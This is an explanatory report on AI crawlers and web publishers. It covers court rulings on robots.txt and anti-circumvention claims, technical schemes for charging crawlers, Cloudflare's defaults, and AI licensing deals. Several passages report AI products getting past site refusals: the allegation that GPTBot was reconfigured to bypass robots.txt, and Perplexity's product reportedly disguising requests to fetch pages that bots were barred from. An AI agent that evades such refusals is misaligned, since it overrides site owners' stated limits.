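Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, Mashable and IGN, sued OpenAI for copying its articles and argued that its robots.txt files were access controls. Judge Sidney Stein, of the federal court in Manhattan, dismissed that claim on 15 December 2025. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025), on Barry Sookman's blog, describes this as the first ruling on the question in an AI copyright case. Stein compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, according to MLex's *US judge rules for OpenAI, says robots.txt files don't control access* (2025). He reasoned that a crawler can reach the page just by "impertinently disregarding the request", as quoted in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* on Eric Goldman's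 blog.

Ziff Davis then tried to add more facts to its complaint. It said that reputable crawlers obey robots.txt by default and that OpenAI had encouraged sites to use it. It also alleged that OpenAI reconfigured GPTBot to bypass robots.txt files after employees found that obeying them hindered their work.

Stein (2025) refused the amendment three days after his first ruling, in a short *Opinion & Order*. He wrote that, even on Ziff Davis's account, the file keeps a crawler out only if its operator chooses to obey it. The new allegations made OpenAI's conduct look worse, but they did not change what the file could do, so Stein did not need to decide whether OpenAI had circumvented anything.

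His reasoning would not apply to a server that recognises GPTBot and refuses to send it the page, because a crawler cannot get the page just by ignoring that refusal.

### Google's claim over its results pages

Google launched a barrier of this kind, SearchGuard, in January 2025. When a search comes from a source Google doesn't recognise, SearchGuard sends a small piece of code that requests information about the browser and its user. An ordinary browser returns this information without the person noticing. Automated systems that submit huge numbers of searches usually can't, so SearchGuard denies them the results.

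SerpApi, a Texas company with about 42 employees, collects Google's search results and sells them to customers, including Perplexity. Google alleges that SearchGuard blocked SerpApi at first, but that SerpApi soon found ways to make automated searches look human. Google sued in December 2025 under the bans on circumventing access controls and supplying tools to do so. In *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping*, Google's general counsel, DeLaine Prado (2025), presented the suit as a defence of other people's copyrighted content.

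Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) reports SerpApi's calculation that, by Google's count of the searches, damages at the $200 minimum would total $7.06 trillion. That is equivalent to $200 for each of 100 million searches a day for 353 days. SerpApi's annual revenue is a few million dollars, so Google also wants a court order to stop the scraping.

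Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, of the federal court in Northern California, dismissed the case on 20 July 2026. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) quotes at length from her order, which gives two reasons. Google had described its results as publicly available information that "often" came with a Knowledge Panel, the information box beside the links, which "may" contain copyrighted material such as a licensed photograph. The judge permanently dismissed the claims about results pages that contained nothing copyrighted, because on those pages SearchGuard was not controlling access to a copyrighted work. For pages that did contain a licensed photograph, Google had not shown that the photograph's owner had authorised SearchGuard, but she let Google try again on that point.

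Summaries of the order differ on why Google lost. Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now* mentions only the missing authorisation. PPC Land's closing summary adds that SearchGuard's purpose was to regulate automated access, not to protect copyrighted work. This resembles SerpApi's argument that Google had called its system "SearchGuard", not "CopyrightGuard". But the quoted passages of the order do not depend on Google's motive, and the definition of an access control does not mention motive.

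The judge ruled only on search results that contain no copyrighted content, so Novaknown goes too far in the other direction when it lists as a final ruling that ordinary search results are not copyrighted works. An extract from a newspaper article may well be copyrighted, but Google would have trouble relying on such extracts in this case. It indexes most newspapers without a licence, so it could hardly claim that they had authorised SearchGuard. It would also have to argue that its results pages are full of other people's copyrighted writing, which is awkward for a company that copies the web without paying. Meredith Rose, a DMCA specialist at the nonprofit Public Knowledge, said that Google had talked itself "into a little bit of a corner".

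Gonzalez Rogers rejected several of SerpApi's other arguments. She held that a company can sue under section 1201 without owning the copyrights, that disguising automated searches as human ones can be circumvention, and that a company can break the ban on tools without selling any.

### Reddit's claim over the same barrier

Reddit sued Perplexity and three scraping companies, including SerpApi, in New York in October 2025. It accused them of taking Reddit posts from Google's results pages rather than from its own site, where it says its barriers kept them out. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) likened them to bank robbers who can't get into the vault and attack the armoured truck instead. It alleged that the three scraping companies had collected almost three billion results pages containing Reddit material during two weeks of July 2025.

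On 31 July 2026, eleven days after Google's defeat, Judge Paul Engelmayer let Reddit's main claims against SerpApi and Perplexity proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* summarises his reasoning. He first had to decide whether Reddit had suffered a harm it could sue over, since its users own most of what it publishes. He accepted harm to Reddit's copyright in the tens of thousands of posts and comments it had written itself, and harm to its reputation. People discuss subjects such as addiction and mental health on Reddit partly because they can delete their posts later, and Reddit says the scraping undermines that protection.

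Reddit also claimed lost income. Google and OpenAI pay to use its posts, and Engelmayer found it plausible that SerpApi's tool had removed Perplexity's reason to pay too. This argument is less circular than the claim that an unpaid licence fee makes copying unfair. The alleged wrong is getting past the barrier, and Reddit can prove that without assuming that Perplexity owed a fee for copying.

Engelmayer rejected SerpApi's argument that only copyright owners can sue, because the DMCA gives a claim to "any person injured" by a violation. He also rejected the company's argument that extracts in search results are too short for copyright to protect. Copyright doesn't protect names, titles and slogans of a few words, but some of the Reddit extracts were several sentences long.

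The defendants mainly objected that a barrier cannot control access to something that anyone can read in a browser. *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004) gives this some support. In that case, an appeals court held that an electronic check between a printer and its toner cartridge did not control access to the printer's software, because anyone who bought the printer could read the software directly. Engelmayer compared SearchGuard to a facial recognition system that opens the door of a house for residents but not for other visitors. SearchGuard does seem closer to that door than to the printer, because a person's browser has to answer the same challenge a bot would get. A federal court in Los Angeles took a similar view in 2007, when it held that Ticketmaster was likely to win a section 1201 claim over software that got past its CAPTCHA.

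If other courts agree with Engelmayer, section 1201 will give sites much of the protection that the hacking law did not give LinkedIn's public profiles, which had no gate. Under his reasoning, a site can create a gate by adding a check for bots while keeping the page open to every human reader.

Engelmayer also found it plausible that the copyright owners had authorised SearchGuard. Reddit's user agreement gives Reddit rights over its users' posts, and its contract with Google restricts how Google may use those posts and requires protection against unauthorised access. He held that owners need not have approved SearchGuard specifically, as long as they had broadly authorised measures to control access.

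Perplexity could not avoid the case by blaming its supplier, SerpApi. Reddit alleged that Perplexity had run the searches and chosen their settings, and Engelmayer held that doing so would make Perplexity itself a circumventor. SerpApi faces a separate claim for supplying the tool.

Engelmayer dismissed three of Reddit's claims. The claim under section 1201(b) failed because SearchGuard controls who receives a results page, not what they do with it afterwards. He held that copyright law preempted the claims for unfair competition and unjust enrichment, although Judge Thompson had found no preemption when she sent similar claims against Anthropic back to state court. He allowed the claim that SerpApi and Perplexity had conspired to get past SearchGuard to proceed.

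### Google's second attempt

At first the two July rulings were easy to reconcile. Engelmayer noted that Google had said only that it held licences, while Reddit had described what its licence required. Google then filed a new complaint on 10 August that tried to fill the gap. PPC Land's *SerpApi faces revived Google scraping claims built on Reddit licensing terms* (2026) sets out the four sources of authority it named:

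- An unnamed partner with copyrights in millions of works required Google to make reasonable efforts to keep out unauthorised third parties.
- An unnamed content provider required Google to ensure that others could not download its material.
- Reddit's licence told Google not to let others extract and commercialise the posts, and Reddit had asked Google to use technical measures against scrapers.
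- Google's privacy policy promised to protect content that users upload.

In its motion to dismiss, SerpApi (2026) complained that Google had paraphrased these contracts without producing them. It argued that a duty to keep out unauthorised parties might only require Google to protect its internal servers from hackers, and that if the contracts required Google to prevent all downloads, it would breach them whenever someone saved a picture from its results. SerpApi also pointed out that one of the two photographs in Google's complaint, a 1921 picture of the baseball player Babe Ruth, was no longer in copyright.

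Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the new complaint on 9 November. Novaknown reports that she rejected all four sources and called the allegations about the first partner "bare and conclusory", but accepted that an owner can give permission without a written contract. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, stresses that the judge did not rule the scraping lawful. She gave Google until 30 November to file a third version. If it did not, the case would end permanently.

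The rulings are now harder to reconcile because one judge accepted Reddit's licence as evidence of authority and the other did not. They may have differed partly because Reddit could rely on its user agreement to show what its users had allowed. SerpApi argued in its motion that Google cited no agreement in which users gave Reddit the power to authorise access controls. Neither judge has to follow the other, so until appeals courts settle how explicit the permission must be, the strength of a section 1201 claim may depend on where the owner sues.

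### What Reddit still has to prove

Engelmayer ruled only on Reddit's allegations, so the ruling does not establish that anyone broke the law, as Search Engine World's *Reddit's DMCA Case Against Scrapers Survives, Despite Google's Earlier Loss* points out. Reddit now has to show that the extracts SerpApi collected were original enough for copyright, and that their owners had authorised the barrier. It also needs evidence that SerpApi's tool got past SearchGuard and that Perplexity used the tool to do so. Reddit says it traced specially marked data from Google's results into Perplexity's system. That would be good evidence that Perplexity's copies of the posts came from Google's results, but would not by itself show how Perplexity got them.

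The lost income may be difficult to prove, because Perplexity might have gone without Reddit's posts rather than pay for them. The court may also have to decide whether circumvention must be connected with infringement. Engelmayer did not decide this because he thought Reddit had alleged a sufficient connection anyway.

### Why owners would pair licences with barriers

Internet Cases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* argues that the ruling favours businesses that document who may use their data and who may protect it. If Reddit wins, data owners will have good reason to protect all the data they license with technical barriers, including on the licensee's site. The licence helps to show that the owner has lost a sale and has authorised the barrier, which in turn gives the owner a claim against companies that never signed a licence.

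Suppose the local newspaper licenses its budget story to an answer engine, which displays long extracts on public pages. A rival could copy the extracts without paying anyone. If the licence required the answer engine to keep bots out, the newspaper could sue the rival for getting past the barrier, and perhaps also the company that supplied the tool used to do it. At the statutory minimum of $200 per act, damages for 10,000 proven acts of circumvention would be $2 million.

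The newspaper should have a simpler case on its own site than Google or Reddit has. It usually owns what its staff write, so its authority to install a barrier is hard to dispute. Nearly every news page also contains some copyrighted text, whereas a site that publishes only prices or sports scores might have nothing for section 1201 to protect. The newspaper could still admit Googlebot, since a crawler with the owner's permission isn't circumventing the barrier. It could give other crawlers the same permission once their operators had paid.

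## How does a website technically charge a crawler?

A newspaper that wants to admit only the crawlers whose operators have paid needs more than a barrier. To sell access to its budget story, it has five tasks:

1. Identify the company that runs the crawler.
2. Learn what the company wants the page for.
3. State a price in a form that software can read.
4. Withhold the page until the operator agrees to pay.
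5. Record the sale, so that someone can send a bill.

Robots.txt does none of these tasks by itself. Most tools that companies and standards groups have built since 2025 handle only one or two, so a working system has to combine several tools.

### Identifying the crawler

A website can't rely on the name a crawler sends to decide whom to charge, because the crawler's operator can choose any name. If the newspaper billed OpenAI for every request that used the name GPTBot, OpenAI could reasonably object that other people had sent some of them. If the newspaper gave free access to any crawler called Googlebot, scrapers would use that name.

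Sites can check a crawler's network address against lists that companies such as Google and OpenAI publish, but each company maintains its own list, and the lists change. Web Bot Auth, a newer method, uses digital signatures instead. The crawler's operator creates a private and a public cryptographic key, and publishes the public key in a directory on its own website. The crawler signs part of each request with the private key and includes the directory's address. The site, or the content delivery network in front of it, fetches the public key and checks the signature. A scraper that copies GPTBot's name can't produce OpenAI's signature without OpenAI's private key.

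A crawler could still try to copy a signature from a genuine request. The sample request in Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) guards against this with a signature that expires after an hour and covers a random number, which the site can refuse to accept a second time.

The signature method is not yet a finished standard. Chowdhury reports that a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted it as a draft on 1 September 2026. The draft covers identity but not permission or purpose. Checking a signature takes little computing power, adding about a fifth of a millisecond to a request in Chowdhury's tests on a single processor.

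However, a site can't make a scraper sign its requests. An unsigned request may come from a reader's browser, so the newspaper still needs something like Google's SearchGuard to distinguish readers from disguised bots. Signatures mainly help honest operators prove who they are, which they have to do before anyone can bill them.

### Finding out what the page is for

A valid signature from OpenAI doesn't show whether OpenAI wants the budget story for training or to answer one person's question. The easiest solution is for each company to run a separate crawler for each purpose, as Lee and Becker ask operators to do in *Your site, your rules*. Since July 2026 Cloudflare has distinguished search crawlers, training crawlers and agents, which fetch a page in real time for a person who is usually waiting. With separate crawlers, a newspaper could admit search crawlers, charge training crawlers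 and decide about agents. It can't choose separately for each purpose when a mixed-use crawler such as Googlebot visits.

Another IETF group, AI Preferences, is writing a standard vocabulary for sites to permit or refuse uses such as training and search. A site can state these preferences in robots.txt or in the headers sent with each page. According to Chowdhury, in September 2026 the vocabulary was at draft 07 and the document on attaching it to pages was at draft 05. The group's charter excludes enforcement and identity checks.

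The big AI companies have moved ahead with a simpler signal. On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted a draft to the group that uses robots.txt's existing grammar but puts a purpose where the crawler's name would normally go:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

These lines disallow training on everything except the press kit, regardless of which company's crawler fetches the content. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the same day to honour the signal. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027, Google aims for early 2027, and OpenAI said it would start in the coming months. Anthropic had begun work on it but gave no date. The draft is Kelley's own submission. The IETF has not approved it, and it expires on 3 May 2027 unless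 he renews it.

Companies will interpret the same line differently. Google will treat it as a block on Google-Extended, an existing setting that covers both training Gemini and grounding answers in the Gemini app (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*). A newspaper that refuses training will therefore also disappear from those answers, unless it adds a separate line for Google-Extended. This does not affect Google Search or AI Overviews.

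Microsoft will treat AI training and AI search grounding separately. Its new grounding preference applies to single pages, and one setting lets Microsoft's own products use a page while keeping it out of the grounding service that Microsoft sells to other businesses. Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*, quotes the company's assurance that sites can use these controls and remain eligible for Bing results. Some sites already refuse AI uses through Microsoft's older NoArchive and NoCache tags. Sasson warns that once Microsoft finds a new preference anywhere on such a site, it will ignore the old tags on every page. From 1 March 2027, the old tags will stop working as AI opt-outs on all sites.

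*Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports two objections to the signal from publishers' representatives. Alex Springer of SPUR, a publishers' standards coalition, objects that silence counts as permission. The draft does not go that far, because a file without the new lines expresses no preference either way, but a company that trains on everything nobody has refused would still treat silence as permission. Paul Bannister of the advertising company Raptive called the signal "window dressing" because the companies have not promised to stop buying text scraped by others. His objection is stronger, because it would apply even if every company obeyed the signal in its own crawling.

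Cloudflare has its own convention, a Content-Signal line that can permit search, refuse training and limit how much of a page a company may reuse. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) found the line on 26 of 569 start-up websites in October 2026. Young software companies want attention more than licence fees, so news sites may well use the line more.

None of these signals includes a price. A developer that finds training disallowed on the newspaper's site still has to write to the newspaper and ask for terms.

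### One paid request on Cloudflare

Pay Per Crawl, which Cloudflare opened to invited customers in July 2025, puts the price into the request. It uses HTTP status codes, the numbers a server returns with each response, such as 200 for success and 404 for a page that doesn't exist. Code 402, "Payment Required", has been in the standard since the 1990s, but the standard never defined how the payment would work.

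Suppose the newspaper charges one cent a page. The sale then takes five steps:

1. An AI company's crawler sends a signed request for the budget story.
2. Cloudflare applies the newspaper's usual security rules, and then checks whether the newspaper has chosen to allow, charge or block this crawler. The newspaper has chosen to charge, so Cloudflare returns code 402 and a header, *crawler-price*, with the amount. It doesn't send the article.
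3. If the company's software accepts the price, the crawler repeats its request and adds a *crawler-exact-price* header that states one cent.
4. Cloudflare sends the article with code 200 and a *crawler-charged* header that confirms the amount.
5. Cloudflare logs the sale. It later adds up what each AI company owes, collects the money and pays the publishers.

A crawler can avoid the extra round trip by including a price cap in its first request, in a header called *crawler-max-price*. If the publisher's price for a story is one cent and the cap is five cents, Cloudflare delivers the story at once and charges one cent. If the cap is half a cent, the crawler gets a 402 response instead.

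The newspaper and the AI company both need an account with Cloudflare, which handles the payment as the seller of record. If a crawler's operator has no account, the newspaper can still set the crawler to "charge", but Cloudflare acknowledges that this effectively blocks the crawler, which receives a price but has no way to pay it.

The protocol as launched is also crude. A site sets one price for all its pages, so an article based on three months of reporting on the city's finances costs the same as the weather forecast. The site can let a chosen crawler in free, but it can't charge two crawlers different amounts. The price doesn't depend on how the crawler uses the article, and nothing in the exchange grants a licence to train on it or quote it. Cloudflare itself asked in its post how it might introduce separate prices for sections of a site and separate licences for training and search.

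A year later, on 1 July 2026, Cloudflare announced Pay Per Use, which pays publishers when their content contributes to an answer. PPC Land describes this as abandoning the charge per crawl, but Chowdhury, writing two months later, still lists Pay Per Crawl as a beta and the new scheme as an experiment. Cloudflare has also announced a more general tool that, according to *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up*, would let sites charge chosen visitors, human or automated, for web pages, datasets and other services.

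### Other ways to post a price

TollBit, a New York start-up, charges bots through a special subdomain, where their operators need an account and pay for each page. It relies on the publisher's server or delivery network to recognise the bots and redirect them there. TollBit sells permission to summarise a page separately from permission to display it in full, so its price can vary with use, unlike Cloudflare's original price.

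In June 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, added a feature to its web firewall for charging AI crawlers. *Charging AI Bots Decides Which Agents Can Still Cite You* (Manic, 2026) describes the Cloudflare and AWS products as tollbooths. Like Cloudflare, AWS can withhold a page because requests reach its equipment before they reach the publisher's server.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is a format for licence terms, with Reddit, Yahoo and the magazine publisher People Inc. among its first backers. Version 1.0 appeared in December 2025. A line in robots.txt points to a file in which the newspaper could allow search for free, charge per crawl for training and charge per use for AI answers. The file can set out far more detailed terms than Pay Per Crawl, but it doesn't stop a crawler that ignores it. A companion protocol lets a server require a licence token, a code that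 shows the crawler's operator has accepted the terms. The server, or a delivery network working for the site, still has to block crawlers without one.

Chowdhury proposes to combine the pieces on the publisher's own server, so that a site wouldn't need Cloudflare or AWS to charge. A file called terms.txt lists a rule for each part of the site and each purpose:

```
Path: /articles/
Purpose: search    allow
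Purpose: train-ai  charge 0.002 USD/request
```

The crawler signs its request with Web Bot Auth, and the signature also covers the page's address and the crawler's declared purpose. If the terms require payment, the crawler attaches a voucher from a payment service. The server checks the request and any voucher, then returns either the page with a signed receipt or a 402 response with the price. It also adds each receipt to a log in which every entry depends on the ones before it, so nobody can delete a sale unnoticed. With Pay Per Crawl, by contrast, the publisher and the AI company both rely on Cloudflare's records.

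In Chowdhury's tests, a paid request took 0.65 milliseconds longer than an ordinary one, too little for a reader or a crawler to notice. But the tests ran on one machine with made-up traffic. The proposal is one researcher's prototype from September 2026, and it would work only if AI companies signed statements of their purposes and payment services issued the vouchers.

| Tool | What it states | What it enforces | Status in late 2026 |
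|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Who runs the crawler | Lets a site reject false identities | IETF group draft |
| AI Preferences | Permitted uses | Nothing | IETF group drafts 07 and 05 (August) |
| Shared training signal | Training allowed or refused, by path | Nothing | One engineer's draft, with support promised by four companies |
| RSL | Permitted uses and how to pay for each | Nothing, unless a server demands a licence token | Version 1.0 |
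| Pay Per Crawl | One price per request for the whole site | Cloudflare withholds the page | Private beta, under revision |
| TollBit | A price for summarising or displaying a page | Recognised bots can't get the page without paying | In commercial use |
| AWS firewall feature | A charge for AI crawlers | The firewall withholds the page | On sale since June |
| terms.txt | Price or refusal, by path and purpose | The site's own server withholds the page | Prototype |

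### Cloudflare's default of 15 September 2026

A price only matters if an AI company can't get the page for free. Many site owners never change their settings, so what crawlers can get for free depends heavily on the defaults that companies such as Cloudflare choose.

In July 2026 Lee and Becker announced new defaults that would start on 15 September. On domains new to Cloudflare, the company would allow search crawlers, but would block training crawlers and agents on pages with advertising. Lee and Becker reasoned that an advertisement is a sign that the owner wants people to see the page. The Next Web's *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline* (2026) reported that the defaults would also cover customers on the free plan who had not changed their settings.

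Under a second, more drastic rule, Cloudflare would treat a mixed-use crawler according to the most restricted of its purposes, so any site that blocked AI training would also block Googlebot, Bingbot and Apple's Applebot. Site owners would have had to choose between blocking AI training and appearing in Google's search results.

Cloudflare retreated before the deadline. On 21 August it announced a milder setting, Disallow, which puts a refusal of training into the site's robots.txt but lets cooperating mixed-use crawlers in for search. PPC Land reports that new customers who say they earn money from advertising would get this setting by default, and that everyone else would start with no restrictions. To qualify as cooperating, according to Cloudflare's *Say it once*, the operator of a mixed-use crawler must:

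- respect a refusal of training in robots.txt;
- offer sites a way to opt out of AI summaries;
- show sites which of their pages it made available for training, along with figures on their search results;
- show publicly that refusing training doesn't harm a site's place in ordinary search.

On 15 September Cloudflare gave Google, Microsoft and Apple the "Accountable" label that exempts their crawlers, under what *Have it both ways* (Cloudflare, 2026) calls a shared model. According to *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026), a site that chooses Disallow keeps Googlebot and Bingbot, while Cloudflare blocks the training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. About 17% of Cloudflare's sites had already been blocking training, and their blocks became Disallow settings. The stricter Block setting now shuts out all three search companies,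 and a related option shuts them out only on pages with advertisements. Even that option would remove most of a newspaper's site from search if nearly every page carried an advertisement.

The September default therefore did not block Google's or Microsoft's crawlers on new sites. As Rijo points out, Cloudflare's documentation still described the July plan in September, and articles based on that documentation can mislead readers.

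Microsoft got its label partly by promising that Bing would let sites refuse AI training in robots.txt. *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google and Apple already honoured a refusal of training, but that Bing did not yet support one in robots.txt. Until February 2027, a site that wants to keep its pages out of Microsoft's training has to use the old tags as well. The reporting condition also looks hard to meet, since PPC Land wrote in August that no major operator gave sites a page-by-page account of what it had taken for training.

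A site can withhold its pages from OpenAI's training crawler until OpenAI pays. It can't charge Google the same way, because Google's crawler has to receive those pages for the site to appear in search.

### How often crawlers obey robots.txt

If crawlers reliably obeyed robots.txt, a publisher could refuse them in the file and wait for their operators to offer money. In a controlled study published in 2025, Kim and colleagues varied the robots.txt files on their own servers and followed 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. According to Mehri and colleagues' summary of the study, compliance differed by type of crawler and fell as the rules became stricter. AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. The study tracked only bots that identified themselves, so its results exclude scrapers that pose as browsers.

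By TollBit's count, the share of AI bot requests that ignored robots.txt rose from 3.3% in late 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. PPC Land reports that in August 2026 TollBit found that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe had reached addresses that sites disallowed. TollBit sells a remedy for this behaviour, and its customers are publishers with reason to refuse crawlers, so its numbers may not hold for the whole web.

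A crawler can obey robots.txt without requesting it before every page, because the standard lets it rely on a stored copy for a day. Another widely quoted figure is therefore weak evidence that AI crawlers ignore the file. ScalePost, which tracks AI traffic on more than 50 publishers' sites, counted about a billion requests in 30 days from the crawlers of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Abu-Fadel reports that only 0.15% of them were for robots.txt. Across 50 sites, that is about 1,000 checks per site per day, which is plenty for four companies if the checks are spread evenly.

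Operators also disagree about when robots.txt applies. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped saying that ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when a user asks for them, obeys the file. It argued that such a fetch isn't automated crawling. Two months later, Anthropic committed to following the file with all three of its crawlers, including the one that acts for users. Some of what TollBit counts as disobedience may therefore come from companies that think robots.txt didn't apply to them.

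In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawler. Cloudflare had set up new websites that no search engine had indexed, disallowed all bots on them and asked Perplexity about them. Perplexity answered with details from the pages. Cloudflare said that when sites blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, requests came from changing networks and were identified as an ordinary Chrome browser. In the same test, ChatGPT read robots.txt and stopped crawling. Cloudflare then removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

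Perplexity called Cloudflare's accusation a sales pitch. It said Cloudflare had wrongly attributed to it traffic from BrowserBase, a cloud browser service that Perplexity used only occasionally. It also argued that an assistant that opens a page to answer a user's question is acting for that user, unlike a crawler, which collects pages in advance.

Cloudflare's test is good evidence that Perplexity's product obtained pages whose owner had refused bots. It is weaker evidence of how much disguised traffic elsewhere on the web came from Perplexity, because Cloudflare had to infer who sent unsigned requests. Signatures would reduce such doubt by letting Perplexity show which requests were its own, but they would not settle whether a user's assistant must obey the rules or pay the prices set for crawlers.

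### After delivery

Headers and firewalls can't control what the buyer does with the budget story once the newspaper has sent it. Chowdhury sorts a site's powers by when they apply. Before sending a page, the server can check the crawler's identity, stated purpose and payment, and refuse the request if any of them is wrong. Afterwards, the publisher can look for evidence that the company broke its promises, though there are some promises it can only write into a contract.

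Suppose an answer engine signs a request that declares "search" and promises to use only short extracts. The signature proves that the company made the promise but doesn't guarantee that it will keep it. If the engine later shows users the whole article, the newspaper can compare the answer with its receipts and cut the company off. According to Lee and Becker, Cloudflare will revoke the Verified status of a bot that abuses a site's content-use signals, and the bot will then lose access to sites across Cloudflare's network. This gives a company with a well-known crawler a good reason to comply, but it doesn't deter anonymous scrapers, which have no Verified status to lose.

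Training is much harder to audit. The newspaper could plant small marks in its text, as Genius did with its apostrophes, and might find them if a model repeated the passage, but most training leaves no such obvious evidence. A contract can ban training, let the publisher inspect the developer's records and set the damages for a breach. A crawler that pays one cent through a 402 response isn't bound by any of those terms unless the two sides have agreed to them separately.

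## Who pays today, how much, and for what?

Most of the money that publishers are known to receive from AI companies comes from privately negotiated contracts, usually for a fixed fee. Little comes through systems like Cloudflare's that charge crawlers for access. Instead of a fixed fee, some buyers pay for each page they fetch, pay when a page appears in a search result or contributes to an answer, or give publishers a share of their revenue. AI companies rarely negotiate with individual local newspapers, so what those newspapers can earn depends mostly on whether these other methods work.

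### Fixed fees for big publishers

News Corp, which had once discussed taking Microsoft's money to leave Google, signed one of the largest known deals with OpenAI in May 2024. In their joint announcement, the companies said OpenAI could show News Corp's journalism in answers to users' questions and use it to "enhance its products", but they didn't say whether this included training. The deal covers new and archived articles from titles such as *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Times* of London and *The Australian*, but nothing from News Corp's other businesses. The companies gave no price and described the agreement only as "multi-year".

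The widely quoted price of OpenAI's deal with News Corp, more than $250 million over five years, comes from *The Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns. The *Journal* originally reported that the deal "could be worth" that much, including credits for using OpenAI's technology as well as cash, so the usual estimate of $50 million a year may overstate the cash.

Amazon's deal with *The New York Times* is smaller, but more is known about the rights it grants. The companies announced it in May 2025 without a price. Two months later the *Journal* reported, in an article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, that Amazon would pay $20 million to $25 million a year in cash for several years. Amazon can train its models on the *Times*'s news and recipes and *The Athletic*'s sports coverage, and can show summaries and short extracts in products such as Alexa. The article also valued OpenAI's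 three-year deal with Axel Springer at $25 million to $30 million or more, roughly $8 million to $10 million a year.

All these figures come from unnamed sources. Companies seldom disclose their own, but Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, did so in May 2024. It told investors that Microsoft would pay more than $10 million up front for access to Informa's content and data, followed by annual payments until 2027. Of all these sums, the up-front payment is the closest to a lump sum for an archive.

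The fees are small compared with the publishers' total revenue. News Corp (2026) reported revenue of $9.03 billion for the year to June, so $50 million would be about 0.6% of it. That total includes property websites and books, which the OpenAI deal doesn't cover. The two divisions that contain the newspapers took in $4.72 billion, and $50 million is about 1.1% of that. The highest reported figure for Amazon's payment is just under 1% of the *Times*'s 2024 revenue.

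Rob Kelly, who used to run licensing at the magazine publisher CMP Media and now keeps a log of AI deals, thinks profit is a better comparison. In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), he calls the money "gravy", because a publisher has already paid for the articles and spends little more to license them. News Corp's accounts support this view. Its News Media division, which includes its British and Australian papers and the *New York Post*, earned $139 million before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. A $50 million fee is more than a third of that, although some of the fee presumably goes to the separate division that publishes the *Journal*. News Corp attributes part of the year's growth in both divisions to content licensing, but doesn't say how much came from AI companies.

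For a publisher that also sues AI companies, legal costs offset some of the income from fees. The *Times* reported spending $10.8 million on its AI litigation in 2024, about half of what Amazon reportedly pays it in a year.

### Charging by the fetch

By July 2025, publishers including Penske Media, *Time* and Trusted Media Brands had signed up to charge bots through TollBit (Davies, *Media Briefing*). TollBit now says that more than 7,000 publisher sites have installed its technology, according to *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026). But a site can install the technology without any bot paying, and no sale with a named buyer and a known total seems to be public for either TollBit or Cloudflare's similar service, Pay Per Crawl.

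AI developers pay for fetched pages, but the money often goes to someone other than the publisher. Companies such as Exa, Parallel and Tavily crawl the web and sell what they collect, mainly to people building AI products. Exa charges $1 for the full text of 1,000 pages. Parallel, which investors valued at $2 billion in April 2026, says more than 100,000 developers use its tools. Jonathan Roberts, chief innovation officer at People Inc., complained to Pachal that such businesses "do not create things, they resell things" and get the content for free.

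These prices make it harder for a newspaper to sell its own pages. If it charges one cent for the budget story, that is ten times what Exa charges for a page. A developer would have a reason to pay the newspaper only if Exa didn't have the story or couldn't give the licence the developer needed.

Publishers can make the story scarcer by blocking bots. Roberts says that tens of thousands of bots try to scrape People Inc.'s sites every day, and that the company blocks all but 38. A paywall may not be enough to keep bots out. A *Financial Times* executive said that one trial account had tried to open about a million articles in eight hours, using 700,000 network addresses.

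### Cloudflare's move to Pay Per Use

In July 2026 Cloudflare said it would begin turning Pay Per Crawl into Pay Per Use. Its reason, given in Conroy's *Making AI search smarter*, is that the number of fetches is a poor measure of how useful a page was. At one cent a fetch, a publisher would earn one cent for a budget story that a crawler collected once and used in 5,000 answers, but $5 for a page that a crawler collected 500 times and never used. Cloudflare also estimates that more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots goes to pages that haven't changed since the last visit, so a company charged per fetch would often pay for text it already had.

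Others had made similar objections a year earlier. Anthony Katsur, who runs the IAB Tech Lab, a standards body for online advertising, told Davies that one crawl might supply 10,000 or 50,000 queries, but the publisher would be paid only once. Paul Bannister of Raptive predicted that AI companies would respond to a charge per crawl by crawling far less.

Cloudflare's first two partners pay for different things. Ceramic.ai, a search start-up, has a "pay-per-query" model under which it will pay publishers who opt in when their content appears in its search results. With You.com, an AI agent can buy a particular piece of premium content when it needs it, without committing in advance. The price is for access to the article, whether or not it ends up in an answer.

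Ceramic also promises each publisher a report showing the most common queries that led to its pages, the page and extract that appeared, and their average position in the results. The newspaper could see that people had asked about the city's budget and that Ceramic had returned its story, but it would depend on Ceramic to count those appearances honestly.

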